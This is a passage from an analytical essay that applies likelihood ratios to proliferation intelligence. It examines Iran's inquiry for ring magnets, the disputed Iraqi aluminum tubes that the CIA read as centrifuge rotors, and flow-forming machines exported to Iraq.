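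He concluded that the order "implies an Iranian intention to greatly expand" Iran's number of IR-1s, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post. One hundred thousand magnets would be enough for 50,000 machines, more than five times as many as Iran then had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013). The Washington Post's *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion* (Warrick, 2013) described the documents as purchase orders.

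Yousaf Butt, a physicist then at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and in Ramsey's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt* that there was no purchase order. Someone had sent a web inquiry with no price, delivery date or letter of credit, which Butt called "one step above a google-search". The Post's ombudsman, Patrick Pexton, largely agreed. *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (Butt 2014) reprints a letter in which Pexton doubted that the notes supported phrases such as "place the order". Because inquiries are free, innocent firms send many more of them than orders, which raises the innocent rate in the likelihood ratio.

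Butt mainly argued that the magnets were ordinary. Loudspeakers, small electric motors, car radiator fans and military field telephones all use ferrite rings. An Iranian company, Taban Magnetic Materials Development, advertised that it made ferrite magnets, so a centrifuge program and a loudspeaker factory had equal reason to buy at home, which makes a foreign order hard to explain for either buyer. A commenter on Arms Control Law's *Yousaf Butt on Washington Post/ISIS Magnets Story* (2013) suggested that a loudspeaker maker was looking for a lower price abroad, but called this "just a hypothesis". A centrifuge program could also have had a reason to look abroad. Albright and Stricker, in *Flawed Bloomberg Article on Iran Nuclear Sanctions*, argued that same month that sanctions were forcing Iran to make poor substitutes for centrifuge goods, though they did not discuss magnets.

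The size ordered was also off by half a percent, which on a 53-millimeter ring is about a quarter of a millimeter, roughly ten times the tolerance in Pakistan's 1991 request. Ferrite is so brittle after firing that makers can change its size only by diamond grinding. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Butt asked why anyone who needed 100,000 rings for a delicate machine would order them slightly wrong. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis offer one possible reason, that buyers often ask for goods slightly off the true specification to get around export controls. That is plausible in general, but export controls did not list rings this weak, so the only reason left to disguise the size was to keep a supplier or customs officer from recognizing it.

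Butt also doubted that a secretive program would advertise its needs on a public website, where so large a request could raise the price. This objection is weaker than the others, because Iran's main enrichment plants were under IAEA inspection, so the program was no secret, and using a trading company helped hide the real customer.

### The argument over strength

Albright blacked out the magnets' dimensions but left in their strength, 3 MGOe. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that agrees on common controls, sets its threshold for such magnets at 10 MGOe. Some commentators took the lower strength as a sign that the magnets could not be meant for centrifuges.

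Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis tested this against the magnets that Pakistan had sought for a centrifuge in 1991. By their conversion, those were weaker still, at 2.4 MGOe, so a magnet of 3 MGOe could work in an old design like the IR-1. They explained the high threshold as a compromise between blocking sensitive technology and letting normal trade continue, a balance that is particularly hard to strike for a machine more than thirty years old. A threshold low enough to cover the IR-1's magnets would also cover a large share of the world's loudspeaker magnets. The group relies instead on a "catch-all" rule, under which members refuse to export even unlisted goods if they have reason to believe that the goods will go to a nuclear weapons program.

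This is a good answer to the objection that the magnets were too weak, but it barely changes the likelihood ratio, because 3 MGOe is a normal strength for ferrite. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis also do not discuss a limit of the comparison. Pakistan's magnets were alnico, which starts with a stronger field than ferrite but loses its magnetism more easily, so the two are not interchangeable in a bearing even when their energy products are equal. Butt had accepted that 3 MGOe could suit the IR-1 but added that it suited many other products, so the two sides hardly disagreed about strength.

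The two sides disagreed about the dimensions, and because these were blacked out, hardly anyone outside Albright's circle could check them. The useful test would have been to search for motors, loudspeakers or meters that take a ring of that exact size. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis wrote that knowing the dimensions would further clarify the matter. Albright's institute replied to Butt in *Preventing the Suppression of Uncomfortable Truths on Iran's Nuclear Program*, and Butt was still calling the story exaggerated in 2014.

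A very small version of the search can use the published dimensions of the P-2 magnet, which Albright's institute has described as similar to the P-1's. Adams Magnetic, an American supplier, lists eight stock ferrite rings. One is 53.3 millimeters across, almost the same as the P-2 magnet, but its hole is 20.3 millimeters wide, compared with 36.8 in the P-2 magnet. In all eight, the hole is at most 57 percent of the outer diameter, compared with 70 percent in the P-2 magnet. Avantor's *Ceramic Ring Magnets* lists a thinner-walled ring of 45 by 35 by 6.4 millimeters in packs of 16, so ordinary buyers do use slim ferrite rings. None of these nine rings matches the P-2 magnet, but nine is far too few to show that no common product does, since a motor factory can have a ring made to any size.

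### Iraq's magnets

Iraq is the best-documented case of magnets that turned out to have other uses. In October 2002, American intelligence listed Iraq's magnet purchases among the signs of a revived nuclear program. IAEA inspectors then checked how Iraq had used the magnets and reported to the UN Security Council on March 7, 2003, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

Iraq had been buying high-strength magnets since 1998 and declared stocks of twelve designs. The inspectors visited research and production sites, went through engineering drawings and analyzed samples. They confirmed that Iraq had used earlier purchases in missile guidance systems, industrial machinery, electricity meters and field telephones. Centrifuge specialists on the team found that none of the declared magnets could go directly into a centrifuge bearing.

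Many of Iraq's purchases violated UN sanctions, as did its attempts to buy magnets. An analyst could infer little from the smuggling, because the sanctions also applied to Iraq's meter and missile factories.

The inspectors' conclusions were limited. They had examined the magnets that Iraq declared, and their review was still open when they reported. They also looked at a June 2001 contract for a magnet production line, which Iraq was apparently not going to carry out. They thought it made economic sense for Iraq to replace imports with its own magnets, but that Iraq's experience before 1991 had probably taught it how to make magnets good enough for centrifuges. They planned to keep monitoring equipment that could be used to make such magnets.

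The twelve designs, none of which matched, are a small sample for estimating the innocent purchase rate. Even if one in five ordinary magnet designs could serve in a centrifuge bearing, an inspector who checked twelve would have about a 7 percent chance of finding none that could.

### Estimating the ratios

The illustrative figures below give the probability that at least one such inquiry comes from a country in a given year. The country has an industrial economy like Iran's, and officials suspect it of hiding a centrifuge program. As with the pressure gauges, each row adds a detail to the rows above it.

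| What officials know about the inquiry | Probability with a program | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is for ring magnets | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| They match an early centrifuge in size and strength | 30% | 2.5% | 12 |
| The buyer wants 100,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 6 |
| A government has separate evidence that the buyer supplies nuclear programs | 0.9% | 0.015% | 60 |

The first row is Butt's point. Every country of this kind has somebody looking for ring magnets, so the inquiry alone is worth nothing.

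The 30 percent in the second row allows for programs that make magnets domestically, use a different bearing or buy without being noticed. The 2.5 percent is an average of two possibilities. If some common motor or loudspeaker uses a ring of this size, perhaps 20 percent of innocent countries would send a matching inquiry in a given year. If no common product does, perhaps 0.5 percent would. Giving the first possibility a 10 percent chance produces an average of about 2.5 percent and a ratio of 12. A thorough search of catalogs and manufacturers' drawings would show which possibility is true, and the ratio would become 1.5 if a common product uses such a ring or 60 if none does. So the most valuable missing fact in the Iranian case was probably whether any common motor or loudspeaker used a ring of this size.

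A near match like the Iranian order would be weaker evidence than an exact match, since a program would usually order the size it needs. How much weaker depends on how often programs disguise their specifications, and nobody has published a count.

The quantity lowers the ratio here, unlike in the earlier example of 500 gauges. Factories that mass-produce loudspeakers or small motors use magnets by the hundred thousand, while a hidden plant of 5,000 centrifuges needs 10,000 plus spares. The assumption in the table is that 10 percent of matching inquiries from programs would be for 100,000 or more magnets, compared with 20 percent of matching innocent inquiries. An order for about 10,000 might well have been more suspicious, because that is too many for a repair shop and rather few for a mass producer.

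The last row depends on why Canada sanctioned Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars in 2012. Canada said the company supported Iran's sensitive nuclear work but published no specific allegation. If Canada had separate evidence, such as an earlier shipment to the enrichment program, the listing adds strong evidence to the inquiry. The table assumes that 30 percent of program buyers and 3 percent of innocent ones would have such a record. But Canada may have acted because of the inquiry, which came first, in late 2011. In that case the listing would repeat the same evidence and the ratio would stay at about 6. An official who began with a 5 percent suspicion would raise it to 24 percent if the ratio is 6 and to 76 percent if it is 60.

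Pakistan's 1994 purchase would score far higher than anything in the table, because the customer was a centrifuge laboratory and the magnets were custom-made. The remaining doubt would be whether the report of the purchase was false, and the intercept made that unlikely.

### A new program or a growing one

The table covers whether a program exists, which was not in question for Iran, because it had declared its plant at Natanz and inspectors visited it. Albright claimed that Iran meant to build many more machines. That claim needs its own likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the inquiry if Iran planned a large expansion divided by the probability if it planned to stay at about the same size.

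The number of magnets helps show whether they were for repairs or for new centrifuges, though it was little help before. Iran had fewer than 10,000 centrifuges, according to the Physics Today comparison, and these contained fewer than 20,000 ring magnets. Albright allowed that Iran would keep some of the new magnets for repairs and spares, but repairs could hardly use up 100,000. So if the magnets were for centrifuges, they were very probably for new ones.

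The innocent explanation still weakens the evidence, however, because a loudspeaker factory would send the same inquiry whether or not the nuclear program was expanding. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 0.5 percent chance of such an inquiry from innocent firms in either case. A program staying the same size adds 0.1 percent, and an expanding one raises the total to 3 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 0.6, or 5. An official who thought a large expansion 20 percent likely should raise that estimate to about 56 percent.

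Other evidence of expansion was easier to get, because IAEA inspectors could count installed centrifuges. Albright and Stricker noted in the same month that Iran was already installing more IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, its underground enrichment plant, and had resumed installing them at Natanz. The inquiry from late 2011, whose outcome nobody knew, added little to that count except some evidence of how far Iran hoped to expand.

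The order was even weaker evidence for a third possibility, a secret plant unknown to inspectors. Magnets for a hidden hall and magnets for Natanz would look the same on a Chinese trading website. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to compare the number of magnets Iran received with the number of machines inspectors could see.

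## Why were the Iraqi aluminum tubes read as centrifuge parts?

In the Iranian magnet case, the most useful missing fact was whether any ordinary product used a ring of the size requested. When Iraq tried to buy aluminum tubes in 2001, American analysts learned within weeks that it already made a rocket from tubes of the same alloy, diameter, wall thickness and length. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies still called the tubes compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the 2003 invasion, American searchers concluded that Iraq had ended that program in 1991.

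### From an order to an estimate

American agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 tubes from Hong Kong, as the New York Times recounted in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of the order. Iraq wanted tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy, each 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in diameter, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. The Nuclear Suppliers Group controls tubes of such alloys wider than 75 millimeters because they can serve as centrifuge rotors, and UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them for any purpose.

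CIA analysts wrote on April 10, 2001 that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Department of Energy (DOE), the US government's main source of nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought that a centrifuge program could use the tubes but that the tubes were more likely meant for a conventional weapon, although they had not yet found one that fitted exactly. By May 9 they had found one, the Nasser 81, a rocket that Iraq fired from the ground in salvos.

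In June, authorities in the Middle East seized a first shipment of about 2,000 tubes. CIA analysts reported that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design by the engineer Gernot Zippe and that their specifications far exceeded those of any known conventional weapon. Over the following year they wrote at least nine more papers, mostly for a small group of senior officials, without adding to those two claims. George Tenet, the CIA director, later testified that he did not know of the dispute until mid-September 2002.

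That month, members of the Senate asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by all the intelligence agencies. Because time was short, the staff took most of the section on the tubes from a recent CIA paper. When the agencies met to settle the text, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) argued that the tubes were for centrifuges, and two other agencies agreed. DOE and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was responsible for assessing rockets, sent nobody, although the text relied on its analysis.

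The summary of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) lists the tubes first among the "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment program and puts DOE's disagreement about them in a parenthesis. DOE accepted, on other grounds, that Iraq was reviving the program. The State Department's analysts did not, and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

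The majority had serious reasons to read the tubes as centrifuge parts. All the agencies, including the dissenters, agreed that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors. Iraq had hidden a large enrichment effort before the 1991 Gulf War, and American analysts had badly underestimated it. Its agents were now shopping for tubes in several countries and hiding who the customer was. According to a passage from Tenet's memoir printed in National Review, one of them tried to get the seized shipment back by claiming it was for race-car parts in Lebanon.

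CIA analysts also had a reason to expect Iraq to choose an outdated rotor material. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter in the 2005 report of the presidential commission on the intelligence failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, explains that Iraq had built better centrifuges with carbon fiber rotors before 1991, but only with extensive help from German engineers. The centrifuges it had built largely on its own had thick aluminum rotors. The analysts therefore expected Iraq to build what it could, even if the machine was a poor one. The Army's specialists, who should have known, had also told them that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets.

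### Two possible buyers

Most of these arguments concern whether a centrifuge program would want the tubes, but the likelihood ratio also depends on whether a rocket factory would want them.

Let r be the chance that Iraq would place the order to make rockets, whether or not it had a centrifuge program. Let c be the chance that a centrifuge program would place it. Without a program, the probability of the order is simply r. With one, the order can come from the rocket factory, or, if the factory does not place it, from the program. That makes the probability r + (1 − r)c, so:

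**ratio = [r + (1 − r)c] / r**

The formula assumes that a centrifuge program would not change how many rockets Iraq wanted. These illustrative figures show how the ratio changes:

| | c = 5% | c = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2% | 3.5 | 16 |
| r = 50% | 1.05 | 1.3 |

The top right cell is roughly the CIA's position, that the tubes suited centrifuges fairly well and almost nobody would use them for rockets. On that view, an official who initially thought a program was 20 percent likely would raise the estimate to 80 percent. The bottom left cell is roughly DOE's position, under which the same official would raise it only to 21 percent.

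The CIA and DOE positions differ on both r and c, but r matters far more. The ratio can never exceed 1/r, so if a rocket factory would place the order half the time, the ratio is at most 2, even if a centrifuge program would certainly place it. An official who accepted DOE's view of rockets and the CIA's view of centrifuges would end at 25 percent, barely above the starting point. If a rocket factory were very unlikely to place the order, the order would be fairly good evidence of a program even with DOE's low estimate of c.

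### The rocket

Iraq began copying the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket, in about 1984 because importing it was expensive. The copy became the Nasser 81. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that Iraq had 160,000 tubes for it in 1989. In 1996 IAEA inspectors found 66,737 of them at the Nasser factory, and Iraq declared their alloy and dimensions, which were the same as those in the 2001 order.

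Analysts could have estimated roughly when Iraq would need more tubes. According to intelligence reports, Iraq was making about 50 rockets a day, or 10,000 a year. At that rate the 1996 stock would have lasted until about 2003, and less time if some tubes were unusable. Iraq had stored them outdoors, where thousands corroded. Shortly before the war, the Iraqis told returning inspectors that Iraq would run out of usable tubes in 12 to 18 months. A factory in that position would probably reorder, so 50 percent is a cautious value for r.

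The Army center's analysts told the estimate's readers that the tubes were "highly unlikely" to be rocket motor cases because the walls were too thick, the tubes too heavy and the tolerances excessive. They had compared the tubes with two American rockets, the Mark 40 and Mark 66, whose walls are about 1.8 millimeters thick, but not with the Nasser 81, because the two main rocket analysts did not know its dimensions. According to *Case Study*, they said they had no access to IAEA information and had never received DOE's papers, one of which had given the dimensions in August 2001.

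Some of this information was in the estimate. A box presenting the Army center's analysis mentioned that inspectors had found tubes of "apparently similar dimensions" in Iraq, and that Iraq said they were 7075-T6 tubes for the Nasser 81. But the CIA's centrifuge analyst believed that the IAEA had tested the Nasser tubes and found none made of that alloy. That would have been a good reason to doubt the match, but the agency had tested different tubes from the same factory. It tested the 81-millimeter tubes only after the dispute became public, and they were 7075-T6, as Iraq had declared in 1996. The US government learned this in February 2003.

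The alloy was not suspicious either. Pentagon engineers who designed the Mark 66 told the Senate committee's staff that high-strength aluminum was the usual choice worldwide for cheap rockets. The Mark 66 used 7075-T6, as did versions of it made in 13 other countries. The Army center later conceded in writing that light rockets typically use this alloy.

A CIA officer proposed getting the exact dimensions of the original Italian rocket, the Medusa, to see whether the tubes might be for rockets. In early September 2002, weeks before the estimate, the CIA turned the idea down, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. The centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had asked the foreign government concerned twice and received nothing. Either way, the CIA did not have the specifications until well after the invasion began. They would have been unusually valuable, since moving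 r from 2 to 50 percent cuts a ratio from 16 to 1.3.

The argument over quantity shows the same neglect of the rocket program. The Army center thought 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because Iraq could fire that many in less than a week of war. Its analyst did not know that Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes earlier and had tried to buy more than 100,000 in some recent attempts, and he had no estimate of how many rockets Iraq produced. If Iraq made 10,000 a year, 60,000 tubes would have lasted six years.

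### The centrifuge

The tubes were also a worse fit for a centrifuge than the CIA's papers suggested. The table gives the dimensions, in millimeters, from the Senate committee's report.

| Tube | Length | Inner diameter | Outer diameter | Wall | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's order, 2001 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
| Nasser 81 rocket tube, declared 1996 | 900 | 74.4 | 81 | 3.3 | 7075-T6 aluminum |
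| Zippe's closest rotor | 332 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 1 | 2000-series aluminum |
| Beams rotor | about 900 | 69.85 | 76.2 | 3.175 | Duralumin |
| Iraq's own early rotor | 651 | 84 | 96 | 6 | Duralumin |

The Beams rotor comes from an earlier centrifuge that the physicist Jesse Beams developed in the United States during the Second World War. It turns on oil bearings instead of magnetic ones. Iraq's first centrifuge was based on this design and suffered from vibration and leaking seals. DOE's analysts pointed out that no one, including Iraq, had ever linked Beams machines into a working enrichment plant.

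The estimate compared the tubes' inner diameter with Zippe's design and their length and wall thickness with Beams's. *Technical Difficulties* (Levi 2004) showed why this proved nothing. An analyst who can compare each measurement with whichever of three centrifuge designs comes closest will find resemblances in many tubes that suit no centrifuge. The rocket comparison was stronger evidence because the tubes matched a single product on every measurement.

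The CIA's chart also listed Zippe's rotor walls as 2.8 millimeters thick, close to the Iraqi tubes' 3.3 millimeters. The figure was inferred from Zippe's unclassified report, which does not state the thickness. DOE's analysts repeatedly said the walls were about 1 millimeter thick, and eventually asked Zippe, who confirmed it. CIA analysts could not tell Senate staff which of the designs Iraq would use. At the meeting on the estimate, the CIA's analyst replied to DOE that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that nobody could guess.

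A wall that thick would have made the rotor heavier but no faster. DOE calculated that it would triple the rotor's weight and kinetic energy, and that Iraq would need a long development effort to redesign the suspension. Iraq could instead have machined the wall down to 1 millimeter, but that would have cut away the surfaces it had paid its supplier to finish so precisely.

The other problem was the tubes' diameter, which was about half that of the prototype centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. A narrower tube must turn faster for its wall to reach the same speed. CIA analysts asked the DOE's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee whether tubes this narrow could enrich uranium at all. Experts there said they could, but badly. Iraq's 1990 prototype could do four to five times as much separation as a centrifuge built from these tubes.

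Because each machine would have been so weak, Iraq would have needed to build and run 10,000 to 14,000 of them to make enough uranium for one weapon a year, according to *Case Study*. DOE's own paper put the number at 12,000 to 16,000. Only Russia and Urenco, the European enrichment company, were known to have run more than 10,000 centrifuges. One DOE analyst told Senate staff his first reaction was that, if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes".

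The order was also several times larger than even such a plant required. The commission's report estimates that the order could have supplied 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, presumably because each 900-millimeter tube would yield two or more short rotors. CIA analysts attributed the excess to Iraq's habit of over-buying, which would leave enough good tubes after inspection removed the bad ones. This is possible, since only four of the roughly 60 steel rotors Iraq made before 1991 passed inspection. But no reporting showed Iraq seeking the tens of thousands of bearings and end caps that so many rotors would need.

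### The spin tests

The CIA paid a contractor to spin the tubes. In the first test, done before the estimate, a tube reached 60,000 revolutions per minute without balancing. The estimate cites this as a rough sign that the tube could serve as a rotor. The intended working speed was about 90,000 revolutions per minute. Stress in a spinning tube rises with the square of its speed, so the test put the metal under only about 44 percent of its working stress.

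In January 2003 the CIA announced that the tubes had spun successfully at 90,000 rpm in further tests. DOE's analysts raised questions, and in May, after the invasion, the CIA issued a corrected report covering 31 tests. One sample had run at 90,000 rpm without visible deformation, but for 65 minutes, not the two hours first reported. Three others reached speeds between 95,000 and 100,100 rpm, and vibration deformed them.

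The CIA took the tests as confirmation that the tubes could withstand 90,000 rpm. DOE replied that a rotor has to run at full speed for years without stopping, so it should be able to spin about 20 percent faster than that before failing, which puts it under about 44 percent more stress. These tubes failed at 7 to 11 percent above working speed. DOE's objection is stronger, although the test equipment may have caused part of the vibration, as the CIA argued about the earlier failures.

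The CIA had not consulted DOE on the tests. Asked why, its centrifuge analyst told Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The tests also addressed c, the less important unknown. Perfect results would have raised c, but with r at 50 percent the likelihood ratio could not have exceeded 2.

### Tolerances, coating and price

CIA analysts thought three features of the order were too good for a rocket. They were most persuaded by the tolerances, the small deviations from the stated dimensions that a buyer will accept. The Army center charted a few of Iraq's figures against those for the American rockets and concluded that Iraq wanted much greater precision. DOE's analysts objected that the chart omitted 25 pages of further tolerances for the Mark 66, which made that rocket the more precise product overall.

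The Pentagon's rocket engineers thought the tubes were more precise than a rocket of this kind needs but "perfectly usable" for one, and they could easily imagine why Iraq would ask for such precise tubes. An inexperienced engineer who copies someone else's design without knowing which dimensions matter will tend to tighten the tolerances on all of them.

DOE also found the tolerances two to five times looser than it would expect for an aluminum centrifuge rotor. Small errors in the evenness of the wall throw a rotor off balance, so DOE expected a tolerance of about 0.01 millimeters there if Iraq meant to use the tubes as delivered. Iraq's requested tolerance was 0.05 millimeters, even after it tightened its requests in 2002. The order was therefore unusual for both a rocket program and a centrifuge program, and the likelihood ratio depends on which would be more unusual.

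If a rocket factory in Iraq's position would order tubes of this size half the time, and one in five of those orders would have tolerances this tight, r falls to 10 percent. If c is 5 percent and every centrifuge order would have these tolerances, the ratio rises from 1.05 to 1.45. If only one in five centrifuge orders would have them, because most would be tighter, the ratio is 1.09. The tolerances would have to be very rare among rocket orders to raise the ratio much. If only one in 50 rocket orders had them, and all the centrifuge orders did, the ratio would be about 6. The Army center in effect assumed they were that rare, but it had not looked at the orders for the relevant rocket.

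As evidence that the tolerances were extreme, the CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that almost every country Iraq approached had said it could not make the tubes. The staff asked for the reports behind this, and he supplied six. Only one described a company that said it could not make them, and it did not mention which specification was the obstacle.

The second feature was that Iraq wanted the tubes anodized, meaning treated to grow a protective oxide layer. CIA analysts noted that Iraq had anodized the molecular pumps in its earlier centrifuges, and in November 2002 the CIA circulated a source's report that Iraq might have thought rotors needed the same treatment. DOE replied that this source had earlier linked the coating to a different enrichment method, gaseous diffusion. Bare aluminum resists uranium hexafluoride well, and a coating can cause trouble in a rotor. *Iraq* (2002),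 a September note from the DOE Office of Intelligence, adds that the seized tubes reportedly had their coating on the outside, while the gas in a centrifuge is on the inside. Anodizing is routine for missile and rocket parts, and it was an obvious request from a factory that had just lost thousands of bare tubes to corrosion.

The price was the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. The estimate reports that Iraq agreed to pay up to $17.50 per tube and presents this as a sign of a special national project. Most of the reports gave $15 or $16, and one gave $10. A DOE analyst telephoned an American manufacturer for a quote on similar tubes without the tight tolerances and was told $19.27. That quote showed that Iraq's price was ordinary, and an ordinary price has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

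The estimate also cites Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the purchase. That claim came from one report by a foreign intelligence service, and two CIA officers later disagreed about what the service's representative had said. Iraq's deputy prime minister was also interested, but he ran the organization that made Iraq's rockets.

Pressure testing pointed more clearly toward rockets. Iraq had filled sample tubes with pressurized fluid, and CIA analysts noted that this stressed the walls about as much as spinning would. DOE replied that engineers routinely test rocket cases this way, because burning propellant presses outward on them, but test centrifuge rotors by spinning them. If rocket makers nearly always run such a pressure test and centrifuge builders seldom do, Iraq's use of it lowers the likelihood ratio of centrifuges to rockets for the whole order.

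### The inspectors' paper trail

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and made the tubes a main focus of their work. By January 8, 2003, according to the Washington Post (2003), they had preliminarily concluded that the tubes were "not directly suitable" for enrichment and were consistent with ordinary rockets. At the Nasser plant they saw workers making propellant and warheads, and they counted about 13,000 finished rockets, all built from the older tubes.

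The inspectors also found out why Iraq had tightened the tolerances. An engineer told them that the ministry in charge wanted a more accurate rocket without major design changes. Iraq already had the other parts, so he could improve only the tubes. Every change needed approval up to the minister, and the inspectors could match each approved change with a later request to suppliers. These records were far better evidence than the officials' word because they were written before the dispute and tied the tight tolerances, the order's most suspicious feature, to the rocket program.

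On March 7, 2003, about two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). CIA analysts rejected this conclusion, and some had already dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

### What the postwar search left unexplained

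The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, interviewed both the rocket makers and the leaders of the former centrifuge program. It concluded in its 2004 report that the purchases were "best explained by" the effort to produce 81-millimeter rockets. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge program, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before redesigning a centrifuge to a new size. His team had needed two and a half years just to understand the design it got from abroad, and some of its best people had since left the country. These witnesses had reasons to deny a program, but the group also drew on captured documents and found no design work on an 81-millimeter rotor.

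The group traced the tolerances to a 17-member committee that met in 2000 to make the rocket more accurate. The committee cut the permitted range of the outer diameter from 0.4 millimeters in the original Italian design to 0.1, and the permitted variation in a tube's weight from 150 grams either way to 30. According to one report from the rocket program, members tightened figures simply to look effective. The head of Iraq's military industries wanted quick results, and engineers feared his anger. One production engineer then went beyond the committee's figures and set the tolerance for wall evenness at 0.05 millimeters, when 0.1 would have been enough, because he might have had to pay for any tubes military inspectors rejected.

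Several details did not fit the rocket explanation. Unable to import tubes, Iraq began making its own in 2002, with diameters that could vary across a 0.3-millimeter range. The army approved them for rockets in January 2003 after successful flight tests, yet Iraq was still asking a Syrian company for tubes made to the stricter standard. Many officers thought the Nasser 81 was a bad weapon because the army had other rockets that covered the same ranges with less scatter. Iraq also told the IAEA that its old German-made tubes met the new tolerances, but a captured quality-control document contradicts this. The survey group attributed the continued foreign orders to bureaucratic momentum and the limits of domestic production.

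These inconsistencies show that the rocket did not need such good tubes. The likelihood ratio, however, depends on whether the rocket program would have ordered them anyway. An unnecessary specification is weak evidence of a second purpose in an organization where engineers had more to fear from a rejected part than from an expensive one. The committee's records also explain almost all the figures in the order.

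In mid-2004 a foreign government told the survey group that somebody had asked a potential supplier for 84-millimeter tubes, 3 millimeters too wide for the Nasser 81's launcher. An Iraqi order for tubes that wide would have had a much lower r than the 60,000 tubes and so, for the same c, a much higher likelihood ratio. The group could not establish that the inquiry came from Iraq. It also noted that Iraq already had 500 tons of solid 7075 aluminum shafts, 120 millimeters across, from which it could have made wider tubes without importing any.

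## What can flow-forming machines and other machine tools show?

When Iraq could not import rocket tubes in 2002, it made its own on flow-forming machines, which squeeze a short, thick cylinder of metal into a long, thin tube. Centrifuge programs use the same kind of machine to make rotors, so governments watch who buys them. But a machine is harder to interpret than a magnet or a tube, which an analyst can compare with a centrifuge drawing. One flow-forming machine can make tubes of many sizes for many purposes over decades.

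### How flow-forming works

To flow-form a tube, the operator slides a preform, a short cylinder with a thick wall, over a hard steel rod called a mandrel. The machine spins the two together while rollers press on the outside of the preform and travel along it. The metal under the rollers gets thinner, and because the mandrel stops it from moving inward, it flows lengthwise and the tube gets longer. The operator may repeat this several times, sometimes heating the metal in between to soften it, before trimming the ends and pulling the tube off the mandrel.

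The mandrel sets the tube's inside diameter, and the gap between mandrel and rollers sets the wall thickness. The amount of metal stays the same, so the tube gets longer as the wall gets thinner. A preform 20 centimeters long, with a 100-millimeter bore and a 10-millimeter wall, becomes a tube about 108 centimeters long if the rollers reduce the wall to 2 millimeters.

Flow-forming makes a tube with no welded seam to split, and working the metal cold also hardens it. Rocket motor cases and centrifuge rotors both need that strength. Aircraft makers use flow-forming for engine shafts and hydraulic cylinders, and car makers use it for wheel rims and gearbox parts. The uses differ most in the precision they require. A wall that is slightly thicker on one side makes a rocket less accurate, but it can destroy a rotor that turns a thousand times a second.

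The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover flow-forming machines that have three or more rollers and can be equipped with computer control, and mandrels designed to form rotors with an inside diameter of 75 to 650 millimeters. The group raised the upper limit for mandrels from 400 to 650 millimeters in 2022 to match its limit for rotors, according to the Federal Register's *Commerce Control List* (2023).

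Many artillery rockets, including Iraq's 122-millimeter one, are also in that size range, so a mandrel that could form a rotor was not necessarily designed for rotors.

### Iraq's machines

Iraq bought most of its flow-forming machines from H+H Metalform, a small German company. Its founders, Dietrich Hinze and Peter Huetten, had worked for Leifeld, an established German maker of such machines. exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*, part of a website that David Albright's institute published in 2003, reconstructs the sales from trial evidence and interviews. The exports to Iraq that it and a companion page describe included these machines:

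| Date | Machines | Actual purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered July 1987 | Nine from H+H, for 27 million marks with accessories | Artillery rocket and grenade factory at Taji | Iraq told inspectors it had made 122 mm rockets on H+H machines |
| Ordered late 1987 | One from H+H, with two rollers | Parts for Scud ballistic missiles | H+H declared it as equipment for making milk and oil separators |
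| Received early 1988 | One from Leifeld | Centrifuge rotors | Apparently idle through the 1980s |
| Ordered December 1988 | One from H+H, with an expanding mandrel | Centrifuge rotors | Arrived at the end of 1989; Iraq never mastered steel rotors |

Iraq had started its centrifuge program in 1987, so an analyst who took the purchase of the nine rocket machines as a sign of a centrifuge program would have been right by luck. Iraq was at war with Iran and would almost certainly have bought the machines anyway, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

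In February 1993, UN inspectors recorded the serial numbers of eight H+H machines at the Nassr plant, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*. The survey group counts nine H+H machines sold to Iraq by 1991, while the contracts in the table total eleven, so one to three machines were not at Nassr when the inspectors visited.

According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, H+H agreed to make about 50 maraging steel rotors in Germany while Iraq waited for its own machine, but could not meet the specifications. By July 1989 the Iraqis were insisting that H+H not ship the new machine until it had proved it could do the job. They turned instead to carbon fiber rotors, which are wound from thread.

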